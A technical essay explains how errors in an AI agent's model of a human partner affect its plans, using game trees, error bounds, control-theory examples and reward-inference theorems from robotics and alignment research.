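# Why the benefits of modeling humans can vanish when the model is slightly wrong

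## Partner models, best responses and three meanings of a near-optimal partner

An AI agent that shares a road with people, plays on their team in a game or helps them write code chooses its actions partly by predicting theirs. Its partner model is its assumption about how the person will act in each situation. Designers can fit a detailed model to data on real people or build known human biases into it, or they can have the agent assume that the person acts well. If the detailed model is exactly right and the agent can compute the best plan for it, no other assumption will give better results. This guarantee no longer holds when the model is slightly wrong, and researchers in robotics, game theory and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want) have spent years measuring how much such errors hurt the agent's results.

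### Policies, best responses and assistance games

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each available action, to every situation. People have policies too, even if they can't write them down. *Into the Minds of the Chefs* (Ruhdorfer, 2023) describes a couple washing up after dinner. One cleans a plate, dries it and hands it over, and the other understands without a word that it goes in the cupboard. Suppose a household robot takes the second role, and its partner model is that the person hands over each plate once it is dry. The best response to a partner model is the policy that earns the most reward if the model is true. Here, that means waiting beside the sink with a free hand. But if the person stacks the dry plates on the counter to put them all away at the end, the robot keeps waiting. This difference between the model and the person is called model mismatch,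 or misspecification in many papers. A robot with a cruder rule, such as clearing whatever is within reach, would have put half the plates away in that time.

A designer computes a best response by holding the partner's policy fixed and optimizing the agent's. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* by placing a model of human play inside the game, so that the partner's moves became part of the agent's environment. This procedure doesn't account for errors in the model, so the agent relies on false predictions as readily as on true ones.

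The robot at the sink may also not know where the plates belong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of ignorance into a formal problem, now usually called an assistance game. It is a common-payoff game, one in which all players receive the same reward. The reward *R* depends on the state of the world, on what the human and the assistant each do, and on a parameter θ that stands for the human's goal. Only the human sees θ. The assistant starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and must learn the rest from what the human does. A pair of policies, one for each player, then has the value

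$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

which is the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The shared reward answers an odd worry that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, and a naive learner would copy the wish and want coffee itself. In an assistance game the robot's payoff comes from the person getting the coffee.

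The definition has barely changed in a decade, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses nearly the same one. But the games have grown larger. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the blueprint, which is one of about 10^400 possibilities. Both gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

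### Where partner models come from

The cheapest way to get a partner model is to assume one, and the usual choice is a Boltzmann-rational person, who picks better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that such a person chooses option *c* from a set *C*, given a reward function *r*, in a form that simplifies to

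$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. If two options are worth 1 and 0, the person chooses the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

The formula also lets us infer a person's reward function from their choices. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function given a choice is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that choice under it. Jeon and colleagues point out that when someone switches a robot off, the robot can treat this as a choice not to leave it running, and infer that whatever it was about to do probably has a low reward.

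Jeon and colleagues derive this formula, the Boltzmann distribution, by supposing we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward. The Boltzmann distribution adds the least further assumption to that. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists another justification, in which finding the best option takes a person effort. It also notes that random-utility models, in which people maximize a randomly perturbed version of their true utility, are just as plausible and common in marketing research.

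A deeper limit is that the formula, as typically used, does not capture errors that people make in a consistent direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as still the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Developers typically fix one β for everyone, which treats all error as random noise. But most people who are told about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the first cannot be more probable than the second. With β at zero or above, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses the worse of two options at most half the time, so the formula cannot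 reproduce this result.

Behavior cloning trains a model, usually a neural network, on recordings of people at work to predict their next action from the situation, without assuming that they maximize anything. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same building task. They cloned five people from 18 recorded sessions, and they used reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) to train an artificial builder that approximates a Boltzmann-rational human. They scored each model by cross-entropy, which measures how badly it predicts the actions of real people. The reward-trained builder scored 12.2 and the best clone 1.9. After three minutes of working alone, the people had finished 25% of a house, the reward-trained builder 79%, and the clone only 9%, apparently because its small prediction errors accumulated. An assistant trained with the reward-trained builder would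 therefore underestimate how much help its user needs, and one trained with the clone would overestimate it. A hybrid that used the clone's predictions to guide a planner finished 26% and predicted people's actions nearly as accurately as the clone.

A third kind of model uses theory of mind, which means it treats the person as an agent with beliefs, goals and their own reasoning about others. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) built such a model for a self-driving car. It assumed that the human driver maximizes a weighted sum of distance from other cars, position in the lane, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. They learned only the weights from data and assumed the rest, including the strong premise that the driver knows what the robot car plans to do. They compared this model with a plain neural network that predicted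 the driver's actions without modeling goals. If the assumed structure is right, a designer needs less data, but Swamy and colleagues say that models of this type will in general fail to capture human behavior perfectly.

The cloned builders and the driver with learned weights are both fitted models because they contain details about how particular people act. A model that described the Linda error would also be a fitted model. The near-optimal assumption is only that the partner acts well, which can describe three quite different partners.

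### Three partners who act well

In team games, a near-optimal partner usually means a coordinating expert, someone who plays their half of the best joint plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an optimal pair of policies as the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned the goal. They add that a real assistant has a harder problem because it has had no such chance to agree on a plan. Self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself, similarly teaches the agent to rely on a partner with its own habits. But several joint plans can be equally good. Two people who meet in a doorway, for example, can both keep left or both keep right. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that trained together on the cooperative card game Hanabi and came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable, which no human would guess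 at once. A skilled person can therefore fail to fit this assumption because they learned other conventions.

Research on inferring goals assumes a different kind of partner, a Boltzmann-rational person who mostly does what serves their goal but sometimes slips. The agent uses this assumption to work out what the person wants. Even a flawless expert of this kind, who never slips, acts as if the robot did not exist, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such behavior is not, in general, the human's half of the best joint plan. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them can do better by giving up a little reward now to make the goal clearer. Later papers distinguish literal humans, who simply act, from pedagogic ones, who also teach.

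In chess or poker the other party is an optimal opponent, whose gain is the agent's loss. Game theorists call such games zero-sum. The standard solution, which the lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* set out, is minimax: the agent picks the policy whose worst case is best,

$$\max_{\pi_i}\min_{\pi_j}U_i(\pi_i,\pi_j)$$

where *U* is the agent's expected payoff, π with subscript *i* is its own policy and π with subscript *j* is its opponent's.

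### Expecting optimal play in two small games

Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why an assumption that worked well in chess and Go can fail in a team. In each tree, the agent goes left or right, then the human goes left or right, and the number at the end is the agent's reward.

In the zero-sum tree, the human wants the agent's payoff to be small. The agent expects 3 if it goes right, because an optimal opponent would then go left, and it expects less from going left. So it goes right, but the human mistakenly goes right too, and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff tree, both players want their shared payoff to be large. The best outcome is 8, which they reach if the agent goes left and the human then goes right. The agent therefore goes left, but the human mistakenly goes left too, and both players get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

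The difference does not depend on the particular numbers. A minimax agent plans for the reply that hurts it most, so any other reply leaves it at least as well off. An agent that counts on the best joint plan assumes the reply that helps it most, so a different reply can only match or lower its result. Ruhdorfer calls this second kind of policy max-max. Minimax guarantees only a minimum result. An agent that knew its opponent's weaknesses might win by more, which is why people build models of poker players.

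Neither calculation accounts for the noisy pursuer. In a modified common-payoff tree, going right pays 6 whatever the human does, while going left still pays 8 or 1, depending on the human's choice. An agent that assumes a coordinating expert goes left, while one that treats the human as an opponent goes right. If the agent assumes a Boltzmann-rational human, its choice depends on β. At β = 1, the human almost always chooses the 8, so the agent goes left. At β = 0.1, the human chooses the 8 only 67% of the time, so going left is worth about 5.7 on average and the agent goes right.

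### How wrong is too wrong, and compared with what

Ruhdorfer draws the natural lesson from the common-payoff tree, that an agent should find the best move given what its partner is likely to do. That calls for a fitted model, and fitted models are never exact. In experiments that Carroll and colleagues ran with the cooking game Overcooked, a planner did well with the exact model of its partner and could do much worse with a merely similar one. So how wrong can a fitted model be before the agent would do better without it? In a common-payoff game the model earns its keep when

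$$J\big(\pi_H,\mathrm{BR}(\hat\pi_H)\big)>J\big(\pi_H,\pi_R^{\mathrm{default}}\big)$$

Here π with subscript *H* is the real person's policy, the same symbol with a hat is the fitted model of it, BR is the best response, and the default is whatever the agent would otherwise have done. The real person's policy appears on both sides. The model's predictive accuracy enters only through the plan it leads to.

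In the modified tree, how much a wrong model hurts depends on the default it is compared with. Going left is worth 1 + 7*p*, where *p* is the chance that the human finds the 8, so it beats the certain 6 only when *p* is above about 71%. Suppose the fitted model puts *p* at 90% and the true figure is 60%. The agent goes left and averages 5.2, which is 0.8 less than it would get from the cautious move to the right. An agent that assumed a coordinating expert would also have gone left, so the model does no worse than that assumption. If the model instead puts *p* at 60% and the true figure is 90%, the agent goes right and gets 6, while the coordinating-expert assumption, which requires no fitting, averages 7.3.

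An assistant can also choose not to help. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports simulations in which a person chooses repeatedly among options while learning which ones give high rewards, and a robot tries to help. With the correct model of how the person learns, the robot improved the results of most kinds of simulated learner. When it instead assumed that the person already knew the best option and only made occasional mistakes, its help could leave them worse off than no help. In a setting like that, an assistant using a fitted model could do better than one that assumes a near-optimal person and still leave the person worse off than no help would.

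## When a small model error costs little and when it costs a lot

A simple example shows how much error a fitted model can contain before the default does better. Suppose an agent must choose one of three actions before its partner goes left or right. Action S earns 10 points if the partner goes left, action J earns 12 if the partner goes right, and each earns nothing otherwise. A safe action earns 6 either way. Under the agent's fitted model, the partner goes left with probability 0.7, so the agent chooses S, which has an expected score of 7, compared with 3.6 for J and 6 for the safe action.

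If the true probability of left is *p*, S earns 10*p*. It earns less than the safe action when *p* is below 0.6, and less than J when *p* is below 6/11, or about 0.545. Underestimating *p* does no harm. If the partner goes left 90% of the time, S earns 9, which is more than the agent expected.

As in the modified game tree, how much error the fitted model can tolerate and still help depends on the default it replaces. If both players receive these payoffs, their best joint outcome is J with the partner going right, so an agent that assumes a coordinating expert picks J. The fitted model does better than that default as long as it overstates the chance of left by less than about 0.155. An agent that assumes an optimal opponent takes the safe action, and compared with that default the model can tolerate an error of only 0.1. The third default is to assume that the partner noisily pursues a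 goal. With β = 1 and left worth one unit more than right, the chance of left is 73%, as before, so the agent would choose S without fitting anything, and the fitted model would add nothing.

The benefit in this example shrinks steadily as *p* falls. At *p* = 0.65, using the model scores half a point more than the safe action. At 0.6 the two score the same, and at 0.59 using the model scores a tenth of a point less.

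### A limit on the loss

A short argument limits how much any wrong model can cost. Let *V*(π) be what the agent really earns by following policy π with the real partner, and let the same symbol with a hat be what it would earn if the partner behaved as modeled. Call the best policy for the real partner π\* and the best response to the model π̂. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, split the loss into three parts:

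$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the model underestimates the payoff of the best policy, and the last is the amount by which it overestimates the payoff of the policy the agent chose. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy under the model. So if the model's estimate of each policy's payoff is off by at most Δ, the agent's payoff is at most 2Δ below that of the best policy.

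The same split works with any default in place of π\*. The policy chosen using the model is sure to beat the default if its predicted advantage is larger than the sum of the model's errors about the two payoffs. If the default's payoff doesn't depend on the partner, as with the safe action, only the error about the chosen policy's payoff remains. S has a predicted advantage of 1 over the safe action, and each 0.1 of misplaced probability changes the payoff of S by 1, so the break-even error is again 0.1.

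In a one-shot choice, misplacing a share ε of the probability changes the expected payoff of any action by at most ε times the range of payoffs, so the agent loses at most 2 × ε × the range. If the true probability of left is 0.5, the model above has misplaced 0.2, and the limit is 2 × 0.2 × 12 = 4.8. The actual loss is 1, because S earns 5 and the best alternatives earn 6. An error of 1% can reduce the agent's payoff by at most 2% of the range, which may erase a thin advantage but cannot turn a good result into a terrible one. That can happen only if a small error about the partner's next move becomes a large error about the value of a whole plan.

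### Errors that accumulate over many steps

The most familiar way for a small model error to grow is over time. When a designer treats the partner as part of the agent's environment, as Carroll and colleagues did, an error in predicting the partner's next move is also an error in predicting the environment's next state. The standard reinforcement learning result for such errors is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002.

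Suppose a task lasts *H* steps and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the model never misplaces more than 1% of the probability of what comes next. An error at any of the *H* steps can make the prediction wrong about all the remaining reward, which is about half the total on average. The older form of the lemma therefore limits the error in a policy's predicted value to 0.01 × *H*(*H* − 1)/2, which grows with the square of the horizon. Lobel and Parr show that this overcounts, because it adds a new 1% of misplaced probability at every step, and over a long task the sum exceeds 100%. They instead track how much the true and predicted futures overlap, which is at least 0.99 after one step and 0.99² after two, and get the tightest possible bound.

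| Steps, and most reward possible | Older bound on the value error | Tight bound on the value error | Limit on the loss from planning (twice the tight bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 73.2 |
| 400 | 798 | 302 | 604 |

With a 1% error per step over 400 steps, the older bound allows an error of 798 in a quantity that cannot exceed 400. The tight bound allows an error of about 302, but the loss from planning can be twice the error. That puts the limit on the loss at 604, which is also above the maximum of 400. Beyond about 160 steps, the tight bound no longer rules out a total loss.

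Real tasks need not be that bad, but the worst case is easy to construct. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight using a world with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives 0. In the true world, the agent can't leave either state, and it starts in the good one. In the model, it has a small probability of moving to the bad state at each step and can't return. If that probability is 1%, the predicted chance of still being in the good state is 37% after 100 steps and under 2% after 400. The predicted total reward over 400 steps is about 98, while the true total is 400.

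The result in that example depends on the slip being permanent. Suppose instead that the agent and its partner can always recover, so that a slip loses at most 5 steps' worth of reward. Then an error of 1% per step changes the value of a 400-step policy by at most 0.01 × 400 × 5 = 20, and the loss from planning is at most 40. The same error rate in the partner model therefore matters much less for a cooking robot, which loses a few seconds when a person hands it the wrong ingredient, than for a self-driving car, whose trip may end when another driver fails to brake as predicted.

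Errors about rewards add up more slowly than errors about what happens next. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds the latter more severe because their effect grows with the square of the effective horizon. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same pattern for models that predict in a compressed internal representation. The reward error accumulates in proportion to the number of steps, while an error in predicting the next state can have a quadratic effect. Mistakes about a partner's behavior are errors about what happens next, so they can also have a quadratic effect. A wrongly inferred goal is a reward error, although it can make the reward badly wrong at every step.

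### Plans that leave the data behind

A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted value, so it tends to choose plans that the model overvalues. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 50, and a model estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The highest estimate will, on average, be about 62.5. The agent will usually choose that plan over a default that is certain to be worth 55, and it will get 50. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this planner overfitting, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists it among the reasons why locally accurate models still fail over long horizons.

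The problem gets worse when the data cover some situations much better than others. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the usual procedure of collecting data, fitting a model and planning with it. In their simulated helicopter example, engineers fit a model to data from an expert flying a maneuver, so the model is accurate near the expert's path. The controller they compute from it then drifts off that path, into conditions where the model is poor.

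Ross and Bagnell proved a bound that measures this mismatch. For a planner that solves its model exactly, the extra cost compared with any other policy π′ is at most

$$\frac{c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma\,C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\varepsilon$$

Here *C* is the range of possible costs at one step, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the model's average prediction error on data like its training data. The two coverage factors, written *c*, are new. Each is the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a situation and how often that situation occurs in the data. If a situation makes up one in a thousand data points but half of the new policy's visits, the factor is at least 500. If that situation never occurs in the data, the factor is infinite and the bound sets no limit.

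The factor for π′ is unavoidable, since no one can expect to match a policy that spends its time where nobody collected data. The factor for the agent's own plan is more troubling because planning tends to increase it. Where data are scarce, the model may badly underestimate costs, and the planner then favors those places. In Ross and Bagnell's remedy, the agent repeatedly acts on its current plan, adds the results to the data, refits the model and plans again. Half of each new batch of data comes from a separate exploration policy. Their guarantee for this procedure no longer contains the factor for the agent's own plan.

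Collecting more data while the agent acts on its own plans corrects a model that is too optimistic, because the agent tries the actions the model overrates and sees the actual results. It does less for a model that is too pessimistic, as Swamy and colleagues found with their simulated drivers. The robot car had trucks ahead of it in the center and right lanes and a human driver behind it. Its best plan was to merge left in front of the human, who would have made room. They trained a neural network on recordings of the human driver near a robot that kept a constant speed. The network did not learn that the driver would yield, so the robot waited for the human to pass. Collecting more data while the robot acted on its own plans didn't help, because it never tried the merge and so never saw the driver yield. The network matched the theory-of-mind model only after Swamy and colleagues added data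 from a robot that already followed the best plan, and it needed about ten times as much data.

The theory-of-mind model had an advantage here because the simulated driver fitted its assumptions exactly. Swamy and colleagues then broke those assumptions, for instance by giving the driver blind spots or a shorter planning horizon. One version of the driver tried aggressively to stay ahead of the robot. The model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot merged in front. The merge was a mistake over the few steps that the robot planned ahead, but it earned more reward over the whole drive than the network's plan did. The wrong prediction had made up for the robot's short planning horizon. Swamy and colleagues warn that in other settings the two faults could make each other worse.

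In an earlier task, the robot started behind the human and had to get the person to move over. Most wrong predictions in that task still led to the right plan, so they didn't hurt the robot's performance.

Ordinary measures of accuracy don't capture any of this. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three versions of a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change, in a task with no human partner where a dot must move between two rooms. The least accurate version's one-step prediction error was seven times that of the most accurate. When the goal was 25 frames ahead, the more accurate versions reached it more often. When it was 100 frames ahead and the planner had 150 steps, the least accurate version succeeded 80% of the time and the other two 26% and 14%. At that distance, the two more accurate versions also finished farther from the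 goal than they would have by moving randomly. Singh tested one small environment with a single random seed, so the numbers could change, but they show that better one-step prediction doesn't guarantee better plans.

### A model that is wrong in one place

A fitted model may predict 99% of a person's recorded moves and still be wrong every time in one situation. Suppose a robot and a person share a kitchen with a narrow passage. The model predicts that the person will step aside when they meet there, but this person always waits for the other to go first. The robot's best response to the model is to wait a moment. The person waits too, so at the next step the robot faces the same situation with the same wrong prediction.

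In the recordings, the passage accounted for one step in a hundred. If the two first meet there at step 100 of a 400-step task, the passage accounts for about three-quarters of the steps, and the model's error rate rises from 1% to about 75%, although neither the model nor the person has changed. In Ross and Bagnell's terms, the coverage factor is about 75. The simulation lemma's guarantee doesn't apply either, because it requires the error to be small in every state, and the model is always wrong in one of them.

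An average over the data hides this kind of error, and planners in cooperative cooking games have got stuck in similar loops. A robot that sometimes moved forward at random would get through the passage. It would also help if the model lowered its estimate of how likely the person was to step aside each time they didn't.

### Feedback and the tilting tray

Control theory, the branch of engineering that designs automatic steering and regulation, has a simpler example in which the same kind of error can be harmless or disastrous. Suppose a robot and a person carry a tray together, and *x* is how far it tilts. Left to the person, a tilt of *x* becomes a tilt of *ax* a moment later. The robot adds a correction *u*, so the next tilt is

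$$x' = ax+u$$

A robot that knew *a* would choose *u* = −*ax* and level the tray in one step. A robot that only has an estimate of *a* uses that instead, and the next tilt is *dx*, where *d* is the error in the estimate. From a tilt of 1, the squared tilts then add up to

$$1+d^2+d^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-d^2}$$

With a perfect model, the sum is 1, which is just the starting tilt. At an error of 0.1 it is 1.01, at 0.5 it is 1.33, and at 0.9 it is 5.26. At an error of 1 or more, the sum is infinite. At 1 the tray never settles, and at 1.1 the tilt grows by 10% each moment, reaching 117 times its original size after 50 moments.

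How accurate the robot's estimate must be to improve on no help depends on the person. If *a* is 0.5, the tray settles on its own with a total of 1.33, so the robot helps only if its error is below 0.5. If *a* is 1 or more, the tray would never settle without the robot, so any estimate with an error below 1 helps.

Control theorists use the term certainty equivalence for designing a controller as if the estimate were the truth, which is the same as choosing a best response to a fitted model. In the tray example, this approach tolerates an error of up to 1. For a time, engineers hoped that optimal controllers in general might tolerate some fixed amount of error. Controllers that measure the full state of a linear system and minimize a quadratic cost do. The system stays stable even when the controller's corrections have only a little over half their intended effect, or many times that effect.

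Most controllers, though, receive only noisy measurements and must estimate the state from them. The standard optimal design for this is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which combines an optimal estimator with an optimal control rule. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reports that this design guarantees no margin for model error.

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables. The estimator assumes a slightly wrong strength for the control signal, so it misjudges the effect of the controller's actions, and the controller responds to an inaccurate estimate of the state. If the signal is more than about 6% stronger than assumed, the system is unstable whatever the design weights. Larger weights shrink the tolerable error toward zero, and when both are 10,000, a signal about 0.01% stronger than assumed makes the system unstable. The controller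 is optimal for its model in each case. Doyle concluded that designers have to check the stability margins of each design separately.

Four decades later, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved a much more favorable result about the same class of controllers. Once the error in the model is small enough, the extra cost of treating the model as the truth is proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the extra cost to a quarter. The tray follows the same pattern, with an extra cost of about 0.01 at an error of 0.1 and about 0.04 at 0.2. The cost curve is almost flat near the best setting of a smooth control rule, so a slightly wrong setting adds very little cost. In the choice among S, J and the safe action, by contrast, the loss compared with the best action stays at zero until the error is large enough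 to make S the wrong choice, and then rises in a straight line.

The two results are compatible because "small enough" means something different for each system. In Mania and colleagues' result, the threshold depends on the system's properties, such as how quickly the ideal controller brings it to rest. Doyle showed that no single margin holds for all systems. The reason, according to Mania and colleagues, is that if a system responds very weakly to control, a tiny error can produce a model that doesn't respond at all, and for some of those models no controller will keep the system stable.

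### The price of planning for the worst

An engineer who doesn't trust the estimate can design for a whole range of models. H-infinity control limits the largest amount by which any disturbance could be amplified, and treats modeling errors as one source of disturbance. A robust Markov decision process does something similar for step-by-step decisions. In place of one set of probabilities for what happens next, the designer specifies a set *U* of plausible ones, and the planner solves

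$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in U}V(\pi,P)$$

where *P* is one way the world, including the partner, might behave. If *U* contains every possible partner, this is the minimax rule for an optimal opponent. If it contains only the fitted model, it is the ordinary best response. The size of the set therefore determines where the agent stands between those two.

Suppose the designer of the three-action agent trusts the estimate of 0.7 only to within 0.2, so the true chance of left could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. At worst, S earns 5, J earns 1.2 and the safe action earns 6, so the robust choice is the safe action. Compared with S, it earns 1 point more if the true chance is 0.5, 1 point less if the model is right, and 3 points less if the true chance is 0.9.

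Other ways of allowing for the same uncertainty favor S instead. A designer could minimize the largest regret, meaning the gap between what the agent earns and what the best action would have earned. The largest regret is 1 for S and 3 for the safe action, so the agent would choose S. Averaging over the range also favors S, which earns 7 on average if all values from 0.5 to 0.9 are equally likely. The agent would choose the safe action only if the designer cares about the worst payoff itself.

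Caution can become extreme over many steps because, in the usual form of a robust Markov decision process, the worst case can occur afresh at every step. Suppose the set *U* allows a 1% chance per step that an activity earning 1 point a step stops earning points forever. Over 400 steps, the robust planner values this activity at about 98 points. It would choose a guaranteed quarter of a point per step instead, for a total of 100, even if the activity would actually have earned 400.

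How cautious a designer should be depends partly on how much data they have. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three approaches to controlling a linear system with unknown parameters. Certainty equivalence uses the single best estimate. Robust control minimizes the worst regret over a region that very probably contains the true parameters. Domain randomization, which is common in robotics, minimizes the average cost over models drawn from such a region. For all three, the guaranteed upper limit on extra cost eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of experiments. Certainty equivalence and domain randomization achieve the best possible rate, while the guarantee for robust control is somewhat worse. But robust control can keep a system stable with a much rougher estimate, so it does better when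 data are scarce.

Numerical experiments by Fujinami and colleagues suggest that robust control falls behind when data is plentiful, though they did not prove that it must. The experiments also suggest that domain randomization needs more data than robust control before it works, but less than certainty equivalence. Mania and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they compared their result for certainty equivalence with an earlier robust controller. Certainty equivalence did better once the error was small, but its guarantee required a much smaller error than the robust controller's did.

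Linear systems are easier to analyze than people. For a linear system, the range of plausible models comes from the statistics of repeated experiments, assuming that the true system has the same form as the model. A designer can calculate a similar range for the parameters of a human model, but no model in that range will be correct if people behave in ways the model's form doesn't allow.

### When every player has a different model

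So far, only the agent has had a model that could be wrong. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) considers games in which every player plans with their own model of the others. Each player works out a Nash equilibrium of the game they believe they are in, then plays their part of it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, from which nobody would gain by changing only their own action. If the players' models differ, their combined actions may not be an equilibrium. The game-to-real gap is the cost a player actually incurs minus the cost they predicted.

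Ferguson and colleagues studied network games, in which each player, such as a firm in a supply chain, gains by matching their action to an outside influence, called a shock, and to the actions of players they are linked to. They proved that however small the disagreement between the players' models, there is a game in which every player's gap is as large as you like.

Their construction has three players in a ring, each responding to one neighbor with strength γ. Suppose each player faces a shock of 0.9 and knows their own shock, but believes the other two face a shock of 1. Everyone then expects slightly more activity from the others than they will see. As γ approaches 1, activity passes around the ring with almost no loss, so the small disagreement compounds.

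| Strength of the links, γ | Gain each player predicts | Game-to-real gap | Loss compared with the best reply to the others' real actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 46 | 0.61 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 4,669 | 6.4 | 0.002 |

The gap grows without limit, but by the same formulas the predicted gain grows even faster, so across the table the gap falls from about 4.5% of the predicted gain to about 0.1%. Had each player known what the others would really do, they could have improved their result by only about 0.002. The game-to-real gap measures how far the result falls short of the prediction, which matters to a firm that has borrowed against its forecast. Whether a partner model was worth having depends instead on the loss from best-responding to a wrong model, which can be close to zero even when the gap is enormous.

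In a second example, the small disagreements are about the links themselves. The gap becomes large there because the shocks are scaled up, which also scales up everything else at stake. For any given network, Ferguson and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gap that disagreements about shocks can cause. The bound is proportional to the size of the disagreement, and it is high only when the network is close to reinforcing its own activity without limit, as the ring is when γ is near 1.

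Their formulas also show which errors matter most to a given player. In an example with ten players, player 4 estimates the shock to one other player as 2 when it is 1. If the error is about player 5, who has the most influence on the network by a standard measure, the gap is 3.11. If it is about the less influential player 3, the gap is 3.78, because players 3 and 4 affect the network in more similar ways. If player 4 could check only one of these two forecasts, it would do better to check the one about player 3.

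## Inferring a person's goals from a wrong model of their behavior

In most of the examples so far, the agent knew the goal and only had to predict its partner. The assistant in an assistance game must also use its partner model to infer the goal from what the person does. When the goal is a reward function, researchers call this inference inverse reinforcement learning.

Small errors in a model of human behavior can matter more for inferring a person's goals than for predicting what they will do. Suppose an assistant that stocks an office kitchen needs to know whether a new employee wants only tea or likes both tea and coffee. Its model assumes that someone who wants only tea takes coffee on one morning in 10,000, and that someone who likes both takes coffee on 40% of mornings. The employee wants only tea, but on one morning in ten she takes coffee because a colleague has already made a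 pot. Over 20 mornings she has 18 teas and 2 coffees.

By Bayes' rule, each tea multiplies the odds that she wants only tea by 0.9999/0.6, or about 1.67, and each coffee divides them by 0.4/0.0001, or 4,000. After 18 teas and 2 coffees, an assistant that started with even odds ends up about 1,600 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer. If its model had given a tea drinker a 10% chance of choosing coffee each morning, the assistant would have favored the right answer by 92 to 1. Errors in inference have no limit like the one on losses in a one-shot choice, because inference depends on ratios of probabilities, which can be enormous when the model gives an action a probability near zero.

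More data only makes the assistant more confident. After 40 mornings at the same rate, the odds for the wrong answer are over 2.6 million to 1. With unlimited data, the assistant settles on the goal whose predicted behavior has the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the real behavior,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

where *p* gives the real probability of each action and *q* the model's. The divergence is 0.60 if she wants only tea and 0.23 if she likes both, so the wrong goal wins.

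### Two theorems about small errors

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives two answers to the question of how wrong an inferred goal can be when the model of the person is nearly right. The reward function depends on parameters θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its model. The paper measures error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters rather than as lost payoff, because people often want to use a learned reward in a new environment, and in some environments a tiny error in the reward causes a large loss.

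Hong and colleagues' negative result, Theorem 2, covers any task with continuous actions, any model and any set of recorded actions. There is always a possible person whose policy is as close to the model as you like, in every state and for every goal, but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. The recorded actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take. Hong and colleagues say the squared error is more than half of its maximum. This is too high if the inferred value is in the middle of its range, where the squared error can be at most a quarter of the maximum, but that is still a large error.

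In a version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 like low numbers, and people with θ near 1 like high ones. The learner sees one choice, 0.99, and infers that θ is near 1. But this person's θ is near 0, and people with such values are about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.99. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they pick from it only about 0.06% of the time, so the KL divergence from the model is only about 0.01.

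The construction is adversarial because it puts the bias exactly where the data fall. It also depends on an unrepresentative sample, because the person picks a number in that interval only about 6 times in 10,000, even though 0.99 is their most likely choice.

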